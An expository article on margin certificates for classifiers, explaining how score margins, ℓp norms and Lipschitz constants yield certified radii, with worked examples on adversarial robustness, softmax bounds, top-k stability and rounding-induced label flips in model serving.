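# Margin certificates: how far scores or inputs must move before a classifier's label changes

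## What a margin certificate promises

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" for a photograph. Most modern classifiers, including neural networks, compute a score for every possible label and return the label with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. A margin certificate uses the margin to prove that no change to the scores or the input smaller than a stated size can alter one particular prediction. Interest in such proofs grew after 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers change their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice. It grew further as many of the proposed defenses failed under closer testing.

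### Scores, labels and the margin

A classifier with K labels maps an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) to a score vector of K numbers, F(x) = (F₁(x), …, F_K(x)). The label is the position of the largest entry, written argmax. For example, a classifier that chooses between cat, dog and rabbit might give a photograph the scores (4.0, 2.5, 1.0). The label is cat, the runner-up is dog, and the margin is the difference between their scores, m = 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. The rabbit's score would affect m only if it overtook the dog's. A tie for the largest score leaves the label undefined, so definitions normally require a strict lead.

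Many networks end with a step called softmax, which takes scores called logits, raises e to the power of each one, and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. In the example, softmax turns (4.0, 2.5, 1.0) into about (0.786, 0.175, 0.039). Softmax never changes the order of the entries, so the label stays the same. For certification, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) considers only the part of the network before softmax.

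The label depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score gives (14.0, 12.5, 11.0), with the same label and the same margin. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 15, but the scores then also move ten times as far whenever the photograph changes, so the label flips for exactly the same photographs as before. A margin therefore means little without a limit on how far the scores can move.

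### Changes to the scores and changes to the input

A classifier's scores can change without any change in the input. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes text classifiers whose scores depend on how the computer carries out the arithmetic. In one comparison, at 16-bit precision and a fixed batch size, switching from one matrix-multiplication routine to another moved the scores by up to 0.219 and flipped 2 of 64 labels. This is a change in score space, the space of score vectors, so if its size is known, it can be compared directly with the margin. A shift of 0.219 per score is too small to overturn a lead of 1.5, so the two labels that flipped must have had much narrower leads.

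More often, the concern is a change to the input, such as a few brightened pixels. The network can enlarge or shrink that change as it computes the scores. A function's Lipschitz constant, written L, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For f(x) = 3x, L is 3, because moving x by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3. When we know L, we can convert a margin in score space into a distance in input space within which the label cannot change.

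A large margin can be badly misleading when L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 at the picture itself, but this fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin shrank slowly enough that the label provably could not change within a distance of about 0.24.

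Distances like these presuppose a way to measure the size of a change that affects many numbers at once. Three measures, or norms, are in common use. Take a change to two numbers, +0.3 to the first and −0.4 to the second:

- The ℓ1 norm adds the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

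The choice of norm decides which changes count as small, so a radius is incomplete unless its norm is stated. For an input of two numbers, moving both by 0.5 is a change of 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 0.71 in the ℓ2 norm and 1.0 in the ℓ1 norm, so a limit of 0.5 allows it only under ℓ∞. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes how the smallest image changes that fool a classifier differ between norms: under ℓ∞ they alter every pixel slightly, under ℓ1 they concentrate on a few pixels (in the extreme case on one), and under ℓ2 they are spread out but still localised. When pixel values from 0 to 255 are rescaled to between 0 and 1 for the classifier, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via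 Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). An ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 lets every value move by two steps, which on a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, adds up to an ℓ2 length of as much as 0.43.

### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for a slightly altered input, found by deliberate search, that a classifier gets wrong. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a hard-to-see alteration that changed the label. In one set of examples, a network labeled altered pictures of quite different things all as "ostrich".

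The same paper showed why random noise is a poor test of this weakness. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, added to handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Harmful directions are rare, so random noise seldom hits one, but an optimisation procedure finds them easily. Models much newer than the networks of 2013 have the same weakness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used attack techniques about ten years old to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models with slightly altered images.

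A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because robustness is a claim about every change within some limit and an attack tries only a few of them. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can move by up to two steps either way, there are about 5³⁰⁷² altered pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines empirical robustness relative to one named attack, and points out that a more effective or unseen attack may still succeed.

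In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven worked by depriving attackers of a usable gradient, the signal that tells an attack which way to alter the image. This stopped the attacks the designers had tried but did not remove the adversarial examples. Using attacks adapted to the problem, Athalye and his co-authors defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. They observe that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none can.

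Testing against attacks is still useful. The two defences in that survey that did not depend on hiding the gradient were both forms of adversarial training, in which the network is trained to label adversarial examples correctly. The critics did not overturn the claims made for the main version. De Palma and colleagues note that resistance to a strong suite of attacks is generally thought sufficient for many practical purposes, but they question whether it is enough for safety-critical uses. Years of failed attacks are evidence that a network is robust, but they do not guarantee that the next attack will fail.

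### Certificates, radii and certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof, computed for one prediction, that no change below a stated size alters the label. The stated size is the certified radius. One can picture a ball around the input, in the chosen norm, throughout which the label is constant. (In randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, the guarantee holds with a high probability that the user sets in advance.)

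A classifier's label survives any change smaller than the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where two labels tie. A certified radius is a lower bound on this distance, and a successful attack, as Hein and Andriushchenko stress, gives only an upper bound. If a proof covers changes up to 0.4 and the best attack needs a change of 0.7, the true distance lies somewhere between the two.

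Researchers grade a whole classifier by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. For example, a classifier might label four of five test images correctly, with certified radii of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and mislabel the fifth with a certified radius of 1.2. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 40%, because only the first two images are both correctly labeled and certified at that radius. Certified accuracy falls or stays the same as the radius increases.

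### Stable does not mean correct

The fifth image in that example has the largest radius and the wrong label. The definition of a certificate allows this because the proof only compares the classifier's answer at one point with its answers at neighbouring points, regardless of what the picture shows. Brau and colleagues note that a confidently wrong model remains confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood, and that proving correctness would require the true label at the moment of use. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to every input keeps that label under changes of any size, even on pictures of other things.

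An attacker can exploit the difference. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) introduced an attack that makes large but visually subtle changes to an image to obtain a wrong label with a strong certificate. In one case, a classifier protected by randomised smoothing certified its label for the original photograph out to a radius of 0.13. It mislabelled the altered version and certified that wrong label out to 0.24. Both certificates were valid. The altered photograph lay outside the certified ball around the original, so the first certificate did not cover it. A reader who took the larger radius as a sign of a more trustworthy label would have trusted the wrong one.

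### Robust and certifiable are separate properties

A classifier is robust at an input if small changes to the input leave the label unchanged, and certifiable there if someone can prove this by computation. Brau and colleagues argue that each property can occur without the other.

A linear classifier can be easy to certify without being robust. Suppose one computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two inputs and answers "yes" when the result is positive. The distance from any input to the boundary is the absolute value of that result divided by √(3² + 4²) = 5. For the input (0.1, 0.05) the result is 0.5, so the label stays the same under every ℓ2 change smaller than 0.1, and a change slightly larger than 0.1 can flip it. This certificate is exact and takes only one division to compute, but it is nearly useless if the inputs routinely vary by several units.

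The reverse case is a robust network without a proof. No one can show one with complete certainty, because that would require the missing proof. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) come close in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained one CIFAR-10 network adversarially, then trained a second with the same architecture, aiming to make its robustness provable. For both networks, the input changes were at most 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

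| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Training for certification | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The share of pictures that a network labels both correctly and robustly must lie between the values in the last two columns. For the second network, those values are little more than three percentage points apart. For the first, the true share could be close to 72%, or far lower if a better attack exists. The entry of about 0% comes from a small trial in which the verification program failed to settle any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. It reflects the limits of current proof methods on that network and is not evidence that the network is fragile. Making the second network provable also lowered its ordinary accuracy by more than nine percentage points.

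### Origins

Margins were a central idea in machine learning long before adversarial examples. Support vector machines, which became popular in the 1990s, separate two classes of training points with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points, and theorists used margins to bound a classifier's errors on new data. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues linked the fragility of neural networks to their Lipschitz constants by bounding how much each layer could amplify a change, and they found that the bounds were large. Hein and Andriushchenko gave the first formal guarantee for individual inputs in 2017. They divided the difference between two scores by a bound on how quickly that difference can change near the input. The method is exact for linear classifiers, and they worked it out for kernel methods (which include support vector machines) and for networks with one hidden layer.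 A year later Tsuzuku and colleagues replaced the local bound with a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network. The result was coarser but needed little enough computation for deep networks, and they trained the networks to make their certified radii larger. Meanwhile, other groups were encoding small networks as problems for automated solvers, the approach known as formal verification. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible ℓ2 guarantee for randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise, improving on looser guarantees by two other groups. Smoothing was then the only certified method that worked at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in a thousand classes. Their classifier reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

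## How far the scores must move in each norm

The photograph with scores of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for rabbit has a margin of 1.5. Its label stays the same under any change to the scores smaller than 1.5 in the ℓ1 norm, about 1.06 in the ℓ2 norm, or 0.75 in the ℓ∞ norm. These limits are exact, because a change of exactly that size can produce a tie.

Here, w is the label with the highest score, s_j is the score of label j, and Δ_j is the change in s_j. Δ is the list of all these changes.

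### The region where one label wins

Label w wins when s_w > s_j for every other label j. Each inequality places the score vector on one side of a flat boundary where w and j tie. With K labels, the region where w wins is the overlap of K − 1 half-spaces. In the example, two planes bound the region where cat wins, one where cat ties with dog and one where cat ties with rabbit.

The score vectors that give a particular label form an overlap of half-spaces, which is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If two models both label a photograph "cat", the average of their score vectors also gives "cat". *Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics* (2026) applies this to whole sets of examples, where any example that two sets of scores both classify correctly stays correct under every mixture of the two.

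The distance from a point to the flat boundary where two labels tie is the gap between their scores divided by the length of the boundary's normal vector, which is perpendicular to it. For the winning label w and a rival j, the normal is e_w − e_j, which has +1 in place w, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. For cat and dog it is (1, −1, 0), and for cat and rabbit it is (1, 0, −1). Every pair of labels gives a normal of the same length, √2 in the ℓ2 norm, so the nearest boundary is the one with the runner-up, which has the smallest score gap. In the example, the tie with dog is 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06 away and the tie with rabbit is 3.0/√2 ≈ 2.12 away.

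### One formula for all the norms

The three norms belong to the ℓp family. The ℓp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. By Hölder's inequality, a weighted sum changes by at most the ℓp norm of the changes in the values being summed times the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The lead of w over j shrinks by Δ_j − Δ_w. This is a weighted sum with one weight of +1 and one of −1, and the ℓq norm of those weights is (1 + 1)^(1/q) = 2^(1/q). A change of size ε can therefore reduce the lead by at most 2^(1/q) × ε, and the label is safe whenever

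m > 2^(1/q) × ε.

The radius in score space is m / 2^(1/q).

| Norm of the change | q | 2^(1/q) | Radius | Example, m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ∞ | 1 | m | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | √2 | m/√2 | 1.06 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 2 | m/2 | 0.75 |

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, write the same factor as 2^(1/p)/2, which is equal because 1/q = 1 − 1/p. The formula does not include the number of labels, so a classifier with a thousand labels and a margin of 1.5 has the same three radii as the three-label classifier.

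Lowering the winning score by m/2 and raising the runner-up by m/2 produces a tie with the smallest possible change in all three norms. In the example, this change is (−0.75, +0.75, 0), and the scores become (3.25, 3.25, 1.0). Its size is 1.5 in ℓ1, 1.06 in ℓ2 and 0.75 in ℓ∞. Other changes that produce a tie are equally small in ℓ1, such as lowering cat by 1.5 and leaving dog unchanged. In ℓ2, that one-sided change has length 1.5, compared with 1.06 when the movement is split between the two scores.

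Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, trace the ℓ∞ rule to work from the 1950s on ranking items whose scores are known only to within an interval of fixed width. If every score can move by up to 0.75, cat's score lies between 3.25 and 4.75 and dog's between 1.75 and 3.25, so the intervals meet only at 3.25. With any smaller limit, the intervals don't overlap and the label must stay cat.

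The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. If every score moves by less than half the smallest margin among the correctly classified examples, those examples all stay correctly classified.

### The proof for ℓ2

The Euclidean case is worth proving in full, because the factor √2 is easy to get wrong. Suppose that a change Δ lets some rival j catch up with w or pass it. Then

s_j + Δ_j ≥ s_w + Δ_w.

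Rearranging gives Δ_j − Δ_w ≥ s_w − s_j. The right-hand side is at least m, because no rival starts closer to w than the runner-up does. So

m ≤ Δ_j − Δ_w.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that if we multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the products, the total is at most the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. Applied to the lists (1, −1) and (Δ_j, Δ_w), it gives

Δ_j − Δ_w ≤ √2 × √(Δ_j² + Δ_w²) ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖₂,

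where ‖Δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The last step holds because ‖Δ‖₂ also counts the movements of all the other scores, which can only make it longer. Putting the two lines together, m ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖₂. Every change that removes w's lead therefore has a length of at least m/√2, and the equal and opposite change described above has exactly that length, so no larger radius is possible.

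Tsuzuku and colleagues published a version of this condition for neural networks in 2018. Their proof first shows that the highest rival score changes by no more than the rival score that changes most, even if a different label comes to hold it. The rest of the proof then has to consider only one rival, however many there are. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove the condition using the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and explain where a common, weaker version comes from.

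The weaker version bounds the two scores separately. A change of Euclidean length ε can lower the winner by at most ε and raise the runner-up by at most ε, so the lead shrinks by at most 2ε, which gives a radius of m/2. This radius is sound but smaller than necessary, because moving both scores by the full ε takes a change of length √2 × ε. In the example, the separate bounds certify a radius of 0.75 instead of 1.06, which is about 29% smaller. Under ℓ∞, bounding the scores separately loses nothing, because that norm lets every score move by ε at once.

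### What happens at a tie

A change exactly equal to the radius can tie w with the runner-up, and the label then depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks whichever tied label is listed first, (3.25, 3.25, 1.0) still gives "cat". A slightly larger change, to (3.24, 3.26, 1.0), gives "dog" under any tie-breaking rule. A certificate therefore covers only changes strictly smaller than the radius.

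Published versions of the condition treat ties differently. Tsuzuku and colleagues allow the margin to equal √2 times the size of the change, so they conclude only that no rival ends up ahead. Kalita and Singh count a tie as a flip. Zhou and colleagues treat a ranking with ties as undefined, so their condition for a stable winner includes equality. All three give the same radius, and the differences matter only for a change that lands exactly on the boundary.

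*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) lets a classifier return more than one label when the top scores are close. For a tolerance ε, it returns every label j for which the score vector is within a Euclidean distance ε of the region where j's score exceeds every other score by at least ε/√2. With ε = 1, this required lead is about 0.71. If the scores are 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for a third label, the classifier returns only "cat". If the "dog" score rises to 3.8, it returns both "cat" and "dog".

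### A shift shared by every score

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the label, but it counts as movement in all three norms. Suppose the three scores move by (+5.0, +5.6, +4.9). The largest movement is 5.6, which exceeds the ℓ∞ radius of 0.75, so the ℓ∞ certificate doesn't apply. But the new scores are (9.0, 8.1, 5.9), so the label is still "cat".

A sharper test looks only at how unequally the scores move. No lead can shrink by more than the difference between the largest and the smallest entry of Δ, so the label is safe whenever

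m > max Δ − min Δ.

Here the range on the right-hand side is 5.6 − 4.9 = 0.7, which is less than 1.5, so the test certifies the label. This range is at most the ℓ1 norm of the change, at most √2 times its ℓ2 norm, and at most twice its ℓ∞ norm, so any change that passes one of the three norm tests also passes the range test.

The range test can still reject a harmless change. If cat's score rises by 1.0 and rabbit's falls by 1.0, the range is 2.0, but cat's lead has grown. According to Zhou and colleagues, rival j overtakes w exactly when Δ_j − Δ_w exceeds s_w − s_j. Checking this for every rival requires all the score changes, whereas the range test needs only the largest and smallest.

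Ignoring the common shift does not enlarge the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius, because each radius depends on the smallest harmful change, here (−0.75, +0.75, 0), which contains no common shift. Its entries average zero, so adding the same nonzero constant to all of them would increase its ℓ2 norm. Its largest and smallest entries are equally far from zero, so the same addition would also increase its ℓ∞ norm. The range test therefore helps only when we know more about a particular change than a limit on its norm.

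If a change to the scores is measured by its range, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest, the smallest change that can alter the label has size m. This result also appears in tropical geometry, where taking the maximum plays the role of addition and ordinary addition plays the role of multiplication. In *Tropical Support Vector Machines*, Yoshida, Takamori and colleagues (2021) define the distance between two vectors as the range of their difference. They restate a 2006 result of Gärtner and Jaggi that the distance from a vector to the nearest tie for first place equals its largest entry minus its second largest. This distance ignores any shift common to all entries, which is useful in their application to recordings of neurons because background activity can raise all the responses together.

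### Softmax probabilities

Many programs output softmax probabilities instead of raw scores. In the example these are about 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039, so the gap between the top two is about 0.61. Change in probabilities is usually measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. Because probabilities add up to one, the total probability that some labels lose equals the total that the others gain, and the total variation distance is this amount. No single label can gain or lose more than this.

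*Same Text, Different Prediction* shows that the label is safe if the probability gap is more than twice the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities. In this example, that allows a distance of up to about 0.305. The limit is exact, because moving 0.305 from cat to dog ties them at (0.480, 0.480, 0.039). This rule is equivalent to the ℓ1 rule, since twice the total variation distance is the ℓ1 norm of the change.

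A logit margin fixes the ratio of the top two probabilities. A margin of 1.5 makes the top label e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as probable as the runner-up, however many other labels there are. The probability gap, which is the difference between those two probabilities, also depends on the scores of the other labels. If a classifier with a thousand labels gives one of them a score of 4.0 and the other 999 a score of 2.5, the logit margin is still 1.5, but the top probability is only about 0.0045 and the gap about 0.0035.

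A limit on the logit changes also limits the change in the probabilities. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the logit changes have a range of D, the total variation distance is at most tanh(D/4), which rises from 0 towards 1 as D grows. For the shift with a range of 0.7, the bound is about 0.17. The gap of 0.61 can shrink by at most twice that, about 0.35, so the label cannot change.

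Going through the probabilities gives a weaker guarantee. In the example, it certifies changes with a range of up to about 1.26, while comparing the logits directly certifies up to 1.5. The guarantee is weaker because the tanh bound has to hold for every possible starting set of probabilities, including those more sensitive than these. When logits are available, it is better to apply the certificate to them.

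### Margins and units

Rescaling the scores rescales the margin and all three radii by the same factor, but the label is no harder to change if the changes in the scores also grow by that factor. A certificate compares the margin with the size of a change, which is valid only if both are in the same units.

Zhou and colleagues divide the margin by twice the largest change in any score, which gives a ratio that does not depend on the units. Leaving ties aside, the top answer is stable when this ratio is at least one. For a margin of 1.5 and changes of up to 0.4, the ratio is 1.5/0.8 ≈ 1.9, and multiplying both by ten leaves it the same. If the scores grow but the changes stay within 0.4, for example because they enter after the scaling, the ratio rises and the top answer is in fact more stable.

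Softmax probabilities have no natural scale either, although they always lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the example's logits by ten raises the probability gap from 0.61 to more than 0.999999, and dividing the original logits by ten lowers it to about 0.05. Neither change affects the label or the order of the scores, so a probability gap near 1 can simply reflect large logits.

Raw margins depend on the scale of the scores, which complicates any method that sets a target for them. Wang and colleagues fine-tune language models with a penalty on selected margins that fall below a required size. They show that multiplying the relevant scores by a large enough factor removes the penalty completely without changing the order of any two candidates. In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that raw margins differ between models and tasks, so they do not use one fixed threshold to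 decide which predictions are fragile. For each setting, they measure margins on separate validation data and set the threshold at a chosen quantile, such as the value that 10% or 25% of the margins fall below.

### When the runner-up is not the nearest rival

The runner-up determines the radius because the three norms weight all scores equally. If some scores can move further than others, a label ranked below the runner-up may be the first to overtake the top label.

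If cat and dog can each move by at most 0.2 and rabbit by at most 3.0, dog can gain at most 0.4 on cat, far less than the 1.5 it needs. Rabbit can gain 3.2 and needs only 3.0, so rabbit can win even though dog cannot. The general test compares each rival's gap with the sum of the rival's limit and the winner's. In the Euclidean version, if rabbit's score moves three times as easily as the other two, the normal to its boundary with cat has length √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16 instead of √2. That boundary is then 3.0/3.16 ≈ 0.95 away, which is now closer than the tie with dog at 1.06.

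Scores can change together because networks commonly compute every score as a weighted sum of the same internal features. If cat and dog use nearly the same weights, a change in the features moves both scores by similar amounts and hardly affects the gap between them. Suppose cat leads dog by 1.5 and rabbit by 3.0, and its weight vector differs from dog's by a vector of length 0.5 and from rabbit's by one of length 2. The features must then move at least 1.5/0.5 = 3.0 to tie cat with dog, but only 3.0/2 = 1.5 to tie it with rabbit, even though rabbit has the lower score.

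One can directly bound the change in the difference between two scores. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) does this for changes to the input, with a separate constant for every pair of labels. The direct bound replaces the more cautious assumption that the winning score falls as far as it can while every other score rises as far as it can.

Even when all scores have the same limit, the runner-up's score determines only how far the scores must move before the label can change, and past that point other labels may win. If every score can move by 1.6, any label less than 3.2 behind the leader can overtake it, including rabbit. Zhou and colleagues call such labels contenders. In search systems that rank thousands of documents or images, they found that the item that displaces the top result often comes from far down the list.

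### Keeping the top k labels

Search engines and recommendation systems return several results, so their users may care whether the k highest-scoring items stay the same. The relevant margin is then the gap between the k-th highest score and the next one down. If no score moves by more than ε, every item in the top k still scores at least the original k-th score minus ε, and every other item scores at most the original next score plus ε. The set therefore stays the same if the gap is more than 2ε, as *PAGR* (2026) shows for a document retrieval system. For the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, the gap replaces m in the earlier formulas.

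*Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) extends the rule to unequal errors, which arise there from compressing the stored documents. The gap must exceed the sum of the largest error bound inside the top k and the largest one outside it. This rule needs only three numbers, but it can be too cautious. Suppose k = 1 and the top label scores 4.0, dog 2.5 and rabbit 1.0, with error bounds of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0. The rule requires a gap of more than 2.2, but the gap is only 1.5. Checking each rival separately shows that neither can overtake the top label, because dog can gain at most 0.4 on it and trails by 1.5, while rabbit can gain at most 2.2 and trails by 3.0.

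A stable top label does not imply a stable top two. With scores of (4.0, 2.5, 2.3) and changes of up to 0.5, cat is certain to stay first, but dog and rabbit may swap places and change the top-two set. With (4.0, 3.8, 1.0), cat and dog may swap places, but they are certain to remain the top two. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, point out that accuracy is different, because a correct label in first place is automatically in the top two. They propose the weaker requirement that the top-k set stay constant for at least one k up to a chosen limit K. This suits a picture of two subjects, where either label would be right and their order is arbitrary.

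Preserving a set does not guarantee the order within it. The complete ranking is guaranteed only if every gap between neighbouring scores exceeds 2ε, and the gaps further down a list are often tiny. The top-k theorem is as sound as the original, but it certifies far less in practice. Zhou and colleagues rounded the weights of classifiers to fewer bits and compared the rankings before and after. Even in classifiers that kept their accuracy, the top-five set stayed exactly the same for only 28–47% of inputs. In their search systems, the gaps below first place were about a tenth of the size needed for the top-k certificate to be useful.

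### Worst-case changes and random noise

All the radii so far are based on the most harmful change of a given size, which random changes seldom produce. Suppose each of the three scores receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The change in the gap between cat and dog then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71. Dog overtakes cat only if the gap shrinks by more than 1.5, or 2.12 standard deviations, which happens about 1.7% of the time. Rabbit overtakes cat only about once in 90,000 draws.

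The noise exceeds the certified radii much more often than that.

| Measure of the change | Certified radius | Noise draws beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1.5 | about 26% |
| ℓ2 | 1.06 | about 21% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.75 | about 35% |
| Range (largest minus smallest) | 1.5 | about 9% |

Most of the draws that fall outside a radius leave the label unchanged, because they raise cat, lower dog, or move rabbit, which is too far behind to matter. A failed certificate is therefore weak evidence that the label will change under random noise. It is more dangerous to mistake a low flip rate for protection against deliberate changes. Even when random noise flips the label only 1.7% of the time, someone who can choose the change can flip it by shifting two scores by just over 0.75 each.

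Some attempts to turn the worst-case limit into a probability add nothing to it. Kalita and Singh examine a bound that puts the chance of a flip at no more than 2B/m, where m is the margin and B is a limit on how far the scores can move. When m is 2B or less, the bound is at least 100% and rules nothing out, and when m is larger, the ordinary certificate already shows that a flip is impossible.

A useful estimate of the chance that the label changes must account for the noise distribution and every rival label. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds a failure probability for each rival label and adds them up to bound the chance that random noise in the input causes a wrong answer. Applying the same approach to noise in the scores of the three-label example gives a total of about 1.7%, nearly all of it from the label "dog".

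Random noise is more likely to change the label when there are many rivals. The classifier that gives one label a score of 4.0 and 999 others a score of 2.5 has a margin of 1.5 and the same certified radii as before, because the worst-case change needs only one rival. But under random noise, the largest gain among the 999 rivals averages about 1.6, and some rival overtakes the top label in more than half of all draws. Each rival has a 1.7% chance of overtaking the top label, and adding up these probabilities gives about 17, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

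The choice of measure also matters more as the number of labels grows. Yoshida and colleagues compared a vector of random entries with one whose entries were all equal, and found that the Euclidean distance between them grew with the square root of the number of entries, while the range grew only with its logarithm. Their entries came from an exponential distribution, and the range grows even more slowly for Gaussian noise. Across a thousand scores, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 15.8 and a range of about 3.2. Certifying a label against a typical draw of this noise would take a margin of more than 22 with the ℓ2 test and about 3.2 with the range test.

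## Applying the certificate to bounded or measured score changes

A certificate needs a limit on how much the scores can change, and sometimes that limit follows from how the scores are computed. If each score is a count of votes, one corrupted voter can shift only one vote. A limit derived this way covers every allowed change. In other systems, the limit has to come from running the classifier under two conditions and measuring the difference in scores. This covers only the changes measured, so extending it to new cases requires a further assumption. Neither approach needs the network's Lipschitz constant.

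### Rounding errors in serving

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 100 gives 101. Software that serves a neural network processes requests in batches, and the shape of the batch can affect the order of the additions. The same text can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

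Kasa, Kasa and Negi measured such effects in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. They trained 180 text classifiers, covering four designs, three sizes, five datasets and three random seeds, and changed one serving setting at a time while keeping the model and the text fixed. They set aside 22 classifiers that hardly beat guessing, since a classifier that always gives the same answer is trivially stable. Repeating a run with identical settings reproduced the scores to the last bit, so any difference came from the setting they had changed.

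At full precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, changing the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved the probabilities by less than 0.00001. Under bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits, changing the batch shape moved one prediction's probabilities by 0.567. That prediction kept its label, but the certificate could not have guaranteed this, because it requires a probability gap of more than twice the shift, here 1.134, and the gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

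Under bf16, most label changes occurred at small margins. Labels changed in 30.6% of cases with a margin below 0.01 and in 0.18% of cases with a margin of 0.25 or more. In one set of 375 label changes, every prediction that changed had failed the certificate's test, as the theorem requires. Only 56.5% of the predictions that failed the test changed.

That test requires the scores from both runs, and anyone who has both can compare the labels directly. A practical rule has to use only the fast run's scores. Kasa, Kasa and Negi tried such a rule on a GPT-2 classifier of film reviews. Their fast setting used bf16 and batches of 32, and their reference setting used full precision and single texts. They chose a margin threshold on 547 texts. On 1,274 new texts, they recomputed the 286 predictions (22%) with margins below the threshold and caught all 44 labels that differed between the two settings.

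This threshold is an estimate, not a proven limit. The researchers tested only one trained model, and the 547 texts contained fewer disagreements than their preset minimum. A rule that misses 6.6% of disagreements would still catch all 44 about one time in twenty. A firmer remedy is to use routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the researchers' tests, this made the scores identical across batch shapes, but large batches took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

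Rounding errors can also build up with the length of the text. Some classifiers score each label by adding up a log-probability for every token (a word or part of a word). If each term can shift by up to ε, the gap between two labels can shift by up to 2Lε for a text of L tokens, compared with 2ε for a classifier that takes its scores from a single position. For 200 tokens and an ε of 0.005, the certificate requires a margin above 2.0 instead of 0.01. In tests on film reviews cut to different lengths, the largest score change under bf16 grew from 0.41 at 32 tokens to 1.53 at 256.

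### Rounding errors in generated text

A language model that always picks its highest-scoring token makes a classification at every step, with the whole vocabulary as its labels. The certificate for a complete text therefore needs a margin above 2ε at every step. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that under bf16, a change of graphics processor moved the gap between the top two tokens by a median of 0.063. Yet the generated text differed between at least one pair of processors for 31% to 100% of the test problems, depending on the configuration. If each token had a 0.1% chance of flipping, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one flip. After the first flip, the two runs are continuing different texts, so the rounding limit no longer bounds the difference between their scores.

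*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) estimates where flips are plausible by comparing the margin with the root-mean-square score change over the whole vocabulary. It presents this as an approximation, not a bound. The estimate can miss flips because the scores of two tokens can change much more than the average, and changes in two scores are enough to change the output.

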